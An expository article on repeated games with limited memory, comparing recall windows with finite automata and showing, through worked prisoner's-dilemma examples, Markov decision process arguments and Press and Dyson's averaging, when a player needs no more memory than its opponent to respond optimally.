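# How much memory a rational player needs against other players, and what equilibria look like when memory is limited

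## Repeated games, strategies and what counts as memory

A repeated game is a game that the same players play many times, so each can use past play to choose the next move. Two firms that set prices every week play such a game, as do two countries that renew a fishing agreement every year. The standard theory lets a player's strategy depend on everything that has happened so far. Theorists of bounded memory study what changes when a strategy can depend on only a limited part of the past, either the last few rounds or whatever a machine with a fixed number of internal states can keep track of.

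The subject grew out of "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon's name for decision making with limited means. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, wrote that Simon's ideas had won worldwide recognition but little influence, partly because the procedures by which people decide are hard to model formally. Memory is easier to formalise than most mental limits. Mailath and Olszewski (2008) note in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* that the game theorist Robert Aumann mentioned two ways of doing it in 1981, the bounded window and the finite machine. Most later work uses one or the other. There is also a practical motive for limiting memory, because the number of strategies in even a simple game repeated a hundred times is vast. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, reckons that this number has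 more digits than there are letters in all the books in the world.

### The games and their payoffs

A stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. It consists of the players, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The running example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoffs in the two versions used here.

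| Player's own move | Other player's move | Standard prisoner's dilemma | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −1 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 0 |

In both versions, defection gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet mutual defection leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation. The payoffs in the standard version are common in teaching, and appear for example in Pommey's lecture slides, *Game Theory*. In the donation game, cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so each payoff is the sum of one part set by the player's own move and another set by the opponent's. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) study games of this kind, which they call additive, in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*. Long-run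 payoffs in an additive game depend only on how often each player takes each action, not on which moves coincide. The standard prisoner's dilemma is not additive, because switching from cooperation to defection gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

In each round of the repeated game, the players move simultaneously and then learn what everyone did, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. The history is the record of all moves so far. A strategy assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every possible history, and a pure strategy never randomises. Because a strategy must cover even histories that may never arise, the number of strategies grows very fast with the number of rounds. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, counting only the opponent's past moves, a player faces one situation in the first round, two possible situations in the second and four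 in the third. The player must choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of these seven situations, which gives 128 pure strategies. A fourth round raises the number to 32,768.

If the players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it. Since they will defect in that round whatever happened earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) sets out this reasoning, which leaves *always defect* as the only outcome. Most of the theory of bounded memory deals with infinitely repeated games, as does most of what follows.

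An endless game yields an endless stream of payoffs, which the players need to turn into a single number. One method is discounting. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a stream u₁, u₂, u₃, … is worth

(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor in front puts payoffs on the same scale as the stage game, so a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 3. A δ near 1 describes a patient player. The alternative to discounting is the long-run average, the limit of the average payoff over the first T rounds as T grows. A gain in a single round always raises the discounted payoff but has no effect on the long-run average.

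The long-run average payoff may not exist, and when it does, it may depend on how play began. If both players cooperate for one round, defect for ten, cooperate for a hundred, defect for a thousand and so on, the running average never settles. Lesigang and colleagues show that the limit exists when both players condition only on the previous round, but that the opening moves can still matter. For example, suppose two players in the standard prisoner's dilemma each copy the other's last move. They average 3 if both open with cooperation and 1 if both open with defection. If one opens with cooperation and the other with defection, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5.

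Some later results hold for stochastic games, a wider class that Lloyd Shapley introduced. In a stochastic game, each round has a state, and the state and the players' actions together determine the payoffs and the odds of the next state. In a fishery shared by two fleets, for example, the state might be the size of the stock. The stock and the fleets' catches then determine this year's profits and the odds that the stock will be large or small next year. A repeated game is a stochastic game with one state.

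### Best responses, equilibrium and the folk theorem

A strategy is a best response to given opponents if no other strategy, including those that use the entire history, earns a higher payoff against them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In a symmetric Nash equilibrium, all players use the same strategy, which is a best response to itself.

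Some authors compare a strategy only with others within the same memory limit. For instance, *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) defines an equilibrium in which no player gains by switching to another strategy that recalls at most a fixed number of rounds. This is an equilibrium of a capped game, in which the limit applies to deviations as well as to the strategies themselves. The requirement appears weaker, because a player with a longer memory might still find a better strategy.

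Constant defection by both players is always a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation can also be an equilibrium if both players use grim trigger, which means cooperating until the opponent defects and then defecting for ever. In the standard version, a player who keeps to this strategy earns 3 per round. A player who departs from it must defect first in some round, which earns 5 in that round and at most 1 in each later round, because the opponent never cooperates again. Counted from the round of the defection, the deviation is worth 5(1 − δ) + δ. Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In the donation game, the condition is 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 1/3.

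The folk theorem generalises this argument. It got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. It says that if the players are patient enough, any division of average payoffs that the stage game can produce can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. In the standard prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1, since a player can always secure 1 by defecting and an opponent who defects allows no more. The theorem therefore covers unequal arrangements as well as fair ones. Suppose that Ann defects while Bob cooperates in every fourth round, and that both cooperate in the other three. Ann averages 3.5 and Bob 2.25. Both averages are above 1, so the threat of permanent defection can sustain the arrangement. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) gives a current statement of the theorem, again using grim trigger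 to enforce the equilibrium.

The folk theorem describes which outcomes are compatible with self-interest but does not predict which of them will occur. It also assumes perfect monitoring and unbounded recall, as *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* makes explicit. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, note that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma if players cannot use any past play. Cooperation therefore requires some memory, but how much is harder to determine and depends on how one defines the amount of memory.

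### Measuring memory by a window

At the lowest level, a player has no memory and uses a stationary strategy, which depends only on the current state of the game. In a repeated game the state never changes, so the player chooses the same action, or randomizes with the same odds, in every round. Shapley proved that equilibria in stationary strategies exist for two players with opposed interests, and Fink and Takahashi later extended the result to any number of players with any interests. According to Zhu and Lin, this is one reason research on learning in stochastic games has concentrated on stationary strategies.

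A K-memory strategy, also called a bounded-recall strategy, depends on the current state and a window of the last K rounds, or on all the rounds so far when there have been fewer than K. Every K-memory strategy is also a strategy of any longer memory, since a player can ignore the older rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pure one-memory strategy specifies five moves, the opening move and a reply to each of the four possible results of the last round, so there are 32 such strategies. A pure two-memory strategy specifies 21 moves, which gives about two million strategies.

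A window may contain the moves of both players or only some of them. Lesigang and colleagues call a strategy reactive if it depends only on the opponent's previous action, self-reactive if it depends only on the player's own, and unconditional if it depends on neither. Tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's last move, is reactive.

Authors also differ on whether a strategy may depend on the date. Mailath and Olszewski allow this for bounded-recall strategies, so a strategy that cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones has a recall of zero. They reserve "bounded memory" for strategies that may not use the date. K-memory strategies as defined here may not use it either, except in the opening rounds, before the window is full.

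### Measuring memory by the states of a machine

An automaton is a machine with finitely many internal states. Rubinstein specifies it by its set of states, its starting state, the action it takes in each state, and a transition rule that determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's move. The size of the automaton is its number of states. The table describes three strategies for the prisoner's dilemma in this way, with each machine's starting state listed first.

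| Strategy | State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| | Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |
| Grim trigger | Trusting | Cooperate | Trusting | Punishing |
| | Punishing | Defect | Punishing | Punishing |
| Forgive once | Clean | Cooperate | Clean | Warned |
| | Warned | Cooperate | Warned | Punishing |
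| | Punishing | Defect | Punishing | Punishing |

Grim trigger differs from tit-for-tat in only one transition: once it has started punishing, it keeps defecting even if the other player cooperates again, when tit-for-tat would return to cooperation.

Neyman gives an exact way to find the size of the smallest machine that can play a given strategy. After any history of play, the strategy determines a strategy for the rest of the game, and the smallest machine needs one state for each different strategy that can arise this way. Grim trigger needs two states, one for grim trigger itself and one for *always defect*. A strategy of forgiving the first defection and punishing the second for ever needs three, because later play depends on whether the player has one pardon left, has no pardon left or has stopped cooperating for good.

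Finite machines also remove one of the difficulties with the long-run average. Two deterministic machines with m₁ and m₂ states have only m₁ × m₂ pairs of states between them, so some pair must recur by round m₁ × m₂ + 1. From then on play repeats in a cycle, and the long-run average is the average over that cycle.

### Why windows and states are different measures

Any pure strategy with a finite window can run on a finite machine that has one state for each possible content of the window. The converse is false. As *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) explains, a machine need not base its play on the latest rounds, so its state can record an event no matter how long ago it happened.

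Whether a limited window is enough for grim trigger depends on whether it includes the player's own moves. If it does, a window of one round is enough, even though a defection in round 1 still matters in round 1,000. The player cooperates in round 1, and afterwards cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. After the opponent defects, the player defects in the next round, and then keeps defecting because its own previous move was a defection. If the window shows only the opponent's moves, no finite length is enough. Suppose one opponent defects in round 1 and cooperates ever after, while another always cooperates. After K further rounds, a window of length K contains only cooperation in both cases, but grim trigger punishes the first opponent and not the second.

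The strategy that forgives once cannot be implemented with a finite window, even one that shows both players' moves. For any window length K, consider two histories of K + 1 rounds in which the player always cooperates, as the strategy requires. In the first, the opponent defects in the first and last rounds, and in the second, only in the last. The last K rounds are identical in both histories, with K − 1 rounds of mutual cooperation followed by a defection, but the strategy requires punishment after the first history and forgiveness after the second. Three states are enough to tell these histories apart. A finite window is not, because forgiving a defection doesn't change the player's own moves, so no record of the defection remains once it drops out of the window.

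This also happens with strategies from the literature. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* gives tit-for-tat a memory of one round, but lists contrite tit-for-tat, a variant designed to recover from mistakes, as depending on the whole history.

Phelan and Skrzypacz (2015), in *Recall and private monitoring*, prove that a strategy run by a machine with D states depends either on at most the last D − 1 rounds or on the indefinitely distant past. One of Rubinstein's examples reaches this limit. The strategy answers a defection with three rounds of punishment and then returns to cooperation, which requires four states. A window of three rounds also suffices if it includes the player's own moves, because the player can count its own recent defections to see whether the punishment is over.

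Conversely, a strategy with a short window can need a very large machine. Consider a player who copies the move that the opponent made ten rounds ago. The window is only ten rounds, but the machine has to keep the opponent's last ten moves in order, and by Neyman's criterion it needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. A machine's state can also depend on moves from before any fixed window, so a result about one measure does not automatically carry over to the other.

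Authors differ in how they classify grim trigger. Phelan and Skrzypacz treat it as a strategy with infinite recall, because they require a strategy to specify what the player does after every history, including those in which the player has departed from its own plan. Suppose a player in the punishing state cooperates by mistake, and the opponent cooperates too. The one-round rule then goes back to cooperation, while the two-state machine continues to punish. Without mistakes, the two produce identical play against any opponent. Neyman counts strategies as equivalent when they produce the same play against every opponent, and the comparisons of windows and machines above use that standard.

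### Randomising once or at every move

Players may also randomise, in one of two ways. A player with a behavioural strategy randomises afresh at every move, while one with a mixed strategy picks a strategy at random before play begins and uses it throughout. Kuhn's theorem shows that each form can reproduce the other when players remember everything, but *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (2022) stresses that the theorem relies on unlimited memory.

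A guessing game shows the difference between a mixture of stationary strategies and a stationary behavioural strategy. In each round the opponent shows heads or tails, and the player, who guesses at the same time, earns 1 if correct. Suppose the opponent tosses a fair coin once, before play, and shows that side in every round. This is a mixture of two stationary strategies. After seeing the result of round 1, the player guesses correctly in every later round, for a long-run average of 1. If the opponent instead tosses the coin again in every round, which is a stationary behavioural strategy with the same odds, no method of guessing has a long-run average above 1/2.

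Zhu and Lin state a theorem that seems to contradict this. According to the theorem, a player in a repeated game gets the same payoff against a mixture of stationary strategies as against an opponent who randomises each round with the same odds. In their proof, however, the replying player chooses actions with fixed odds regardless of history, so the proof covers only replies that are also stationary. The guessing game shows that the theorem fails without that condition. Zhu and Lin do show that the equivalence can fail when the game has several states or when the strategies in the mixture depend on past play.

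An opponent could imitate the single toss with a behavioural strategy by tossing in round 1 and then repeating its own last move. That takes one round of memory instead of none. Other mixtures need far more memory. Suppose a player draws, with equal odds, either a strategy that cooperates with probability 0.9 in every round or one that cooperates with probability 0.1. To reproduce this without the initial draw, the player would have to base the probability of cooperating in each round on how likely each strategy is, given the player's own moves so far. That likelihood depends on how many more times the player has cooperated than defected. The difference can grow without limit, so neither a finite window nor a finite set of states is enough, unless the player also randomises something other than the choice of action.

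Chance can enter a machine through its initial state, its actions or its transitions, and *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* shows that these choices yield classes of strategies with different powers. The mixture just described needs only two states if the machine draws its starting state at random. In *Should I Remember More Than You?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený use machines that randomise over actions but have deterministic transitions, which depend on both players' moves. Including the player's own move matters only if the machine randomises, because a deterministic machine's state already determines its move. Without that dependence, a randomising machine could toss a coin in round 1, but its state could not record the result.

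### Three questions about limited memory

These definitions allow three questions about how much memory a rational player needs. The first is whether a player ever needs more memory than a limited-memory opponent has in order to reply optimally. Levínský and colleagues prove that the player does not when facing a single opponent with a finite window or machine, but the answer can differ when the opponent is drawn at random from several types. The second is whether a player can gain by giving up memory if the others know and adjust. The third is what equilibria look like when every player's memory is short, whether because the players choose short strategies freely, because a cap rules out longer ones, or because, as in Rubinstein's model, each state of a machine slightly reduces its player's payoff.

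## Why an opponent with limited memory can be answered with the same memory

A player whose opponents remember only the last K rounds can play a best response while remembering only those K rounds too. A repeated game offers the same moves and payoffs in every round, so an old round can affect a player's prospects only through the way the opponents react to it, and opponents who have forgotten the round cannot react to it. Bridge is different because the cards already played determine which cards are left. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, point out that a bridge player who remembers every card has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick.

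### Turning the game into a one-player problem

Zhu and Lin prove the result for stochastic games with discounted payoffs. Suppose every player but one has fixed a K-memory strategy, which may randomise at every move, and the remaining player knows these strategies. Let S be the current state and H the record of states and actions in the window. The other players' strategies determine the probability π(b | H, S) that they will choose the combination of actions b. Because they randomise independently, this is the product of their separate probabilities.

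The player can now treat the pair (H, S) as the state of a one-player problem. Taking action a gives an expected payoff in the current round of

r(H, S, a) = Σ π(b | H, S) u(S, a, b), summed over all b,

where u is the player's payoff in the stage game. The window then slides forward. The latest round enters it and, if the window was already full, the oldest round drops out. Write slide(H, S, a, b) for the new window. The probability that the next pair is (H′, S′) is

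P(H′, S′ | H, S, a) = Σ π(b | H, S) T(S′ | S, a, b), summed over all b with slide(H, S, a, b) = H′,

where T gives the odds of the next state of the game. When K is at least 1, the new window records b, so the sum has at most one term.

Neither formula depends on rounds from before the window. The player therefore faces a Markov decision process (MDP), a one-player problem in which the current state and action alone determine the expected reward and the probability of each possible next state. The number of states is finite. For example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with K = 2 has 21 states: one empty window, four windows of one round and sixteen of two rounds. A rule that assigns one action to each state is a pure K-memory strategy in the original game. It remains to prove that some rule of this kind does at least as well as any strategy that uses the whole history.

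### Why the one-player problem needs no further memory

The proof gives each state x of the MDP a value v(x) that satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

v(x) = max over a of [(1 − δ) r(x, a) + δ Σ P(y | x, a) v(y)], with the sum over all next states y.

Exactly one set of values solves this equation. Putting any two guesses at the values through the right-hand side multiplies the largest gap between them by at most δ. Repeating this step therefore brings all guesses together at a single solution.

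No strategy earns more than the value of the starting state, however much memory or randomisation it uses. By the Bellman equation, (1 − δ) times the expected payoff in round 1, plus δ times the expected value of the state in round 2, is at most the value of the starting state. The same bound applies to the state in each later round. Applying it repeatedly shows that the expected discounted payoff over the first n rounds, plus δⁿ times the expected value of the next state, is at most the value of the starting state. Because payoffs are bounded, the δⁿ term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the bound also holds for the strategy's total expected discounted payoff.

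If a player always takes an action that attains the maximum, each of these inequalities becomes an equality, and the player earns exactly that value. To do this, the player needs to know only the current state of the MDP, and doesn't need to randomise, since an average over several actions cannot exceed the best of them. In the original game, this rule is a pure K-memory strategy and a best response. It is also optimal after every history, including those the player reached by mistake.

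If K = 0, the opponents' strategies are stationary, and so is the best response. When the opponents have memories of different lengths, the player needs a memory as long as the longest of theirs. This follows from the case of equal lengths, since every K-memory strategy is also a strategy with any longer memory. Zhu and Lin state it as a corollary in the final version of their work.

The theorem guarantees that one best response has memory K, but others may use more. For example, a player who always cooperates against grim trigger could instead cooperate until round 100, check the whole record for defections, and continue cooperating after finding none, with the same payoff. To test whether a given reply is optimal, it is therefore enough to compare it with a finite list of pure K-memory strategies. *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated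 prisoners' dilemma* (2021) derives the same fact from the Bellman equation for players who learn by trial and error. Against a fixed opponent, a learner with a longer memory than the opponent's has the same optimal strategy as a learner with an equal memory.

### The best response to tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last move, so two states are enough to describe what the player faces in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat is about to cooperate in the friendly state, where play begins, and about to defect in the hostile state.

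| State | Player's move | Payoff now | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Cooperate | 3 | Friendly |
| Friendly | Defect | 5 | Hostile |
| Hostile | Cooperate | 0 | Friendly |
| Hostile | Defect | 1 | Hostile |

A rule picks one move for each state, so there are four rules. Two of them cooperate in the friendly state. They never reach the hostile state, so both give 3 in every round. A player who defects in both states gets 5 − 4δ, the same as for defecting against grim trigger. The remaining rule defects in the friendly state and cooperates in the hostile one. It produces the payoffs 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth

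(1 − δ)(5 + 5δ² + 5δ⁴ + …) = 5(1 − δ)/(1 − δ²) = 5/(1 + δ).

By the theorem, no strategy, however long its memory, can beat the best of these three values. Permanent defection is at least as good as alternation when (5 − 4δ)(1 + δ) ≥ 5, which simplifies to δ ≤ 1/4. Alternation is at least as good as cooperation when 5 ≥ 3(1 + δ), which simplifies to δ ≤ 2/3. The best response is therefore to always defect when δ is below 1/4, to alternate when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and to always cooperate when it is above 2/3. At each threshold, the strategies on either side are equally good.

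| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Alternate, starting with defection | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.17 | 4.20 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.33 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.78 | 1.80 |

The thresholds are easier to picture if δ is the probability that the game continues for another round, as in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ). Cooperation is the best response to tit-for-tat if this number is more than three, and permanent defection is best if it is less than one and a third.

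Cooperation is worthwhile against grim trigger when δ is at least 1/2, but against tit-for-tat only when δ is at least 2/3. After a defection, tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the defector has cooperated for one round at a payoff of 0, whereas grim trigger never does. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, two players using grim trigger are in equilibrium, but two using tit-for-tat are not, because either would gain by alternating between defection and cooperation.

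Alternation requires the player to remember its own last move. Without any memory, the player can only cooperate with some fixed probability p in every round. At δ = 1/2 this is worth 3 + p(1 − p)/2, which is at most 3.125, compared with 3.33 for alternation. So the player needs one round of memory here, although outside the middle range a constant action does just as well. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games*, state that for each K there is a K-memory strategy to which no strategy with a shorter memory is a best response. K rounds of memory are therefore always enough against a K-memory opponent and sometimes necessary, though Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, identify a class of games and opponents for which fewer are enough.

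### Press and Dyson's averaging argument

Press and Dyson had already reached the same limit on useful memory in a different way. Using long-run average payoffs, they replaced any long-memory strategy, good or bad, with a shorter-memory one that gives both players the same payoffs. They could therefore study strategies that remember one round, including the extortionate strategies their paper is best known for, and conclude that these work against opponents with any amount of memory.

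Let player X have the shorter memory and player Y the longer one. Write H₀ for the recent rounds that both remember and H₁ for the older rounds that only Y remembers. Given the history, the two players choose their moves x and y independently, so the probability of the pair is P(x | H₀) P(y | H₀, H₁). Now hold H₀ fixed and average over the older rounds, in the proportions in which they occur in the course of play. Since X's probabilities do not depend on H₁, they come outside the sum, which leaves

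P(x | H₀) Q(y | H₀), where Q(y | H₀) = Σ P(H₁ | H₀) P(y | H₀, H₁), summed over all H₁.

Q is a strategy that uses only H₀. If Y switches to it, each pair of moves occurs as often as before, and long-run payoffs depend only on those frequencies. (The argument takes for granted that the frequencies settle down and that the opening moves do not affect them.)

Suppose, for example, that X plays tit-for-tat and Y repeats a pattern of three cooperations and a defection. Once play has settled into its cycle, Y's payoffs are 0, 3, 3 and 5, an average of 2.75. To follow the pattern, Y has to distinguish the first round of mutual cooperation in each cycle from the second. A player who remembers only one round cannot do this, but can get the same average by cooperating with probability 1/2 after mutual cooperation and with certainty after any other outcome. Both players then cooperate in half of all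 rounds, Y alone defects in a quarter, and X alone defects in the remaining quarter, so each player averages 2.75.

The replacement strategy depends on the opponent. If X always cooperated, Y's four-round pattern would include three rounds of mutual cooperation, two of which Y follows with cooperation, so the replacement would have to cooperate after mutual cooperation with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2. As Press and Dyson note, Y would have to play or simulate the game long enough to learn the right averages. The equality also holds only on average over all histories. After a particular history, the original strategy and its replacement may have different prospects (*Evolutionary consequences of behavioral diversity*, 2016).

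Averaging preserves both players' payoffs for every strategy Y might use, but the replacement strategy generally randomises and works only against the given opponent. The MDP argument concerns only the best payoff, but it yields a pure strategy that is optimal after every history. Zhu and Lin's longer proof of their theorem combines the two arguments by averaging over the forgotten rounds before turning to the MDP. As written, the averaging uses the overall probabilities of the older rounds, but it needs their probabilities given the rounds still in the window. Those conditional probabilities can change from one round to the next, so the averaged strategy might have to depend on the round number. The direct MDP argument at the end of their proof does not have this problem.

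*Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) extends the averaging result to discounted payoffs. It proves that, against an opponent who remembers only the last K rounds, any strategy can be replaced by a K-memory strategy without changing either player's discounted payoff, whatever the payoffs of the stage game are.

Long memory can still help a strategy in a population, even if it earns no more against a given short-memory opponent. In evolutionary models, a strategy's success depends on how it fares against copies of itself as well as against rivals. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that a player with a long memory can use a sequence of moves to recognise others playing the same strategy, and treat everyone else differently. The averaged replacement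 earns the same payoff against a short-memory rival but does not allow this kind of recognition. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only short-memory opponents, because a copy of a long-memory strategy also has a long memory.

### Memory that players can update round by round

Nothing in the MDP argument depends on memory being a window. Levínský and colleagues work with any way of classifying histories, which they call a factor. The opponent looks up the class of the current history and chooses an action, or odds over actions, for that class. Their theorem has one main condition, which is that the old class and the latest round together must determine the new class. They call such a factor recursive. If φ(a₁, …, aₜ) is the class after t rounds with action combinations a₁, …, aₜ, there has to be a function g with

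φ(a₁, …, aₜ) = g(φ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁), aₜ).

A window meets the condition, because the player updates it by adding the latest round and dropping the oldest. An automaton also meets it, with its transition rule as the function g. The theorem is that a player facing an opponent with a recursive factor has a pure best response based on the same factor. The proof uses the earlier MDP, with the class x in place of the window H. In a stochastic game, the state of the MDP is the pair of x and the current game state. The result extends to several opponents who use the same factor, because the player can treat them as a single opponent who chooses a combination of actions.

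Dilip Abreu and Ariel Rubinstein proved that in discounted repeated games, for every deterministic finite automaton, another with no more states earns the highest possible payoff against it. Levínský and colleagues, who describe this theorem, extend it to machines that randomise over actions and show that the responding machine still does not need to randomise.

This covers strategies that the result for windows does not, such as forgiving one defection. No finite window is enough to play that strategy, but a machine with three states can play it, so the player faces an MDP with three states. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the opponent defects for ever after a second defection, and the player can then do no better than 1. After one defection, the player gets 3 by cooperating for ever and 5 − 4δ by defecting, so cooperation is better if δ is above 1/2. At the start, a patient player should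 therefore defect once immediately and then cooperate. This gives 5(1 − δ) + 3δ, or 5 − 2δ, which is more than 3 for every δ below 1.

With discounted payoffs, there may even be infinitely many classes. For example, an opponent might cooperate as long as the player has cooperated at least as often as it has defected. This opponent's behaviour can depend on moves from any distance back, but a single running total is enough to produce it and to choose a best response. The theorem also covers windows whose length changes with the date, provided the window never grows by more than one round at a time. If it grew faster, the opponent would have to recover rounds that had already dropped out. When the window's length changes, the best response may depend on the date as well, since the opponent's strategy does.

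Levínský and colleagues use an example with two classes of histories to show that the condition matters. In each round, player 1 gives or withholds a gift, and player 2 moves left or right. Player 2 earns 1 for each gift and nothing otherwise. Player 1 gives only after histories in the "give" class, which contains the one-round histories in which player 2 moved left and the three-round histories in which player 2 moved right in round 3. All other histories are in the "withhold" class. Gifts are therefore possible only in rounds 2 and 4, and player 2 can get both by moving left in round 1 and right in round 3.

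Player 2 cannot do this with player 1's classes alone. The empty history before round 1 and the two-round history before round 3 are both in the "withhold" class, so player 2 must move left with the same probability p in both rounds. Its discounted payoffs then sum to δp + δ³(1 − p), while a player who can count rounds gets δ + δ³. With δ = 0.9, the first sum is at most 0.9 and the second is 1.629.

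The classes in this example are not recursive. A move to the left changes the class from "withhold" to "give" in round 1, but leaves it at "withhold" in round 3. Player 1 therefore could not carry out the strategy by storing and updating only the current class, and would also have to track the round number. If player 1's memory includes the round number, the theorem applies again, and player 2 needs to remember no more than the class and the round number.

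Less artificial summaries can fail the condition too. In an example from LaPorte and colleagues, a player tracks only whether the opponent cooperated twice, once or never in the last two rounds. If the count is one and the opponent then defects, the new count is one or zero, depending on which of the two rounds contained the cooperation. Of the roughly ten billion ways to sort the possible two-round histories of a prisoner's dilemma into classes, only 78,721 are recursive. But the classes can always be split further until they become recursive, which in the worst case means keeping the complete record of the window. There is therefore always a best response with memory K to an opponent who uses a crude summary of the last K rounds, though the same summary may not be enough for that response.

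The player must also remember the same player's moves as the opponent does. If the opponent looks only at the player's last K moves, the best response that the theorem provides also depends on those moves, which are the player's own. A player who looks only at the opponent's last K moves may do worse. LaPorte and colleagues give an example in the donation game, with an opponent that always cooperates if the player cooperated in both of the last two rounds, cooperates with probability 0.85 if the player cooperated in one of them, and never cooperates if the player cooperated in neither. Among strategies that look only at the other side's last two moves, the best response is to copy the opponent's strategy, which gives a long-run average of 2. A player who alternates between cooperation and defection keeps the opponent cooperating 85 per cent of the time and averages 3 × 0.85 − 0.5, or 2.05.

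Levínský and colleagues draw a related conclusion for games in which players see a public signal instead of each other's moves. If a player's opponents act only on public signals, the player gains nothing by also using private information such as its own past moves.

### Patient players and long-run averages

In the tit-for-tat example, the best response changes with the discount factor δ, but stays the same once δ is above 2/3. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a rule that is optimal for all δ close enough to 1. There are only finitely many pure rules, and the payoff of each from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in δ. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or cross only finitely often, so above some δ₀ < 1 the ranking of the rules no longer changes and one rule remains optimal.

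Levínský and colleagues use this theorem to strengthen their own result for games with finitely many states, when the opponent also has finitely many classes. One pure strategy based on the opponent's factor is then a best response for every discount factor from some δ₀ upwards. The same strategy is optimal for the long-run average, even if running averages do not converge, because the expected lower limit of its average payoff is at least as high as the expected upper limit of any other strategy's.

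Being best for all patient players is a stricter requirement than being best in the long-run average. Against the opponent who forgives once, always cooperating gives a long-run average of 3, and so does defecting in round 1 and cooperating afterwards. Only the second strategy is a best response for discount factors just below 1, because its one-off gain of 2 raises the discounted payoff but has no effect on the long-run average.

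### Where the theorem stops

The result fails when the last round is known. Chen and colleagues state, without giving the proof in their short paper, that some one-memory strategy has no best response of any fixed memory length once the game is long enough. Tit-for-tat is an example. In a standard prisoner's dilemma of T rounds, the only best response to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. A player with memory K can't do this if the game has at least K + 2 rounds. The player should cooperate in round K + 1 and defect in round T, but can't tell the two apart because it remembers only K rounds of mutual cooperation before each.

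A strategy that depends only on the last K rounds cannot take into account how many rounds are left. If it could, the player could work backwards from the end, finding the best action for each window in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on. In a long game, ignoring the number of rounds left lowers the average payoff only slightly. Constant cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 2 less in total than the best response, or 2/T less per round in a game of T rounds, which is 0.01 when T is 200. Levínský and colleagues prove a general result for finite games and finite memories. For any margin, however small, their strategy for patient players comes within that margin of the highest possible average payoff in all sufficiently long games.

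The theorem also assumes finitely many actions, because with infinitely many a player may have no best response. In an example by Levínský and colleagues, both players repeatedly choose numbers between 0 and 1, and player 2's payoff in each round is the sum of the two numbers. Player 1 opens with 0, and afterwards chooses 1 if player 2's last number was below 1, and 0 if it was exactly 1. Player 2 wants to get as close to 1 as possible without reaching it, but for any number below 1, a slightly larger one is better.

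Finally, the player must know which strategy it faces. If the opponent is drawn at random from several types before play begins, rounds before the window may contain evidence about its type, and the window no longer determines the odds of its next move.

### The cost of finding the best response

Chen and colleagues represent the player's problem as a graph. Each possible K-round history is a point, with arrows to the histories the player can bring about next. Against a deterministic opponent, a player who cares about the long-run average payoff should head for the reachable loop with the highest average. Against tit-for-tat with K = 1, there are six loops that visit no point more than once. The best is constant cooperation, which averages 3. The next best is cooperating twice and then defecting, which averages 8/3, and the worst is constant defection, which averages 1.

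With n actions for each player and a memory of K rounds, the graph has n²ᴷ points and n²ᴷ⁺¹ arrows. In the prisoner's dilemma, a memory of one round gives 4 points and 8 arrows, but five rounds give 1,024 points and ten give more than a million. Chen and colleagues prove that computing the best response takes at most n^O(K) steps, meaning n to a power that grows in proportion to K. For a game with a known end after T rounds, they show that the smaller of two bounds applies. One is of the order of T × n²ᴷ⁺¹, the number of steps needed to go through all the arrows once per round. The other is of the order of n⁶ᴷ × log T, which is smaller only if the game is very long compared with the size of the graph.

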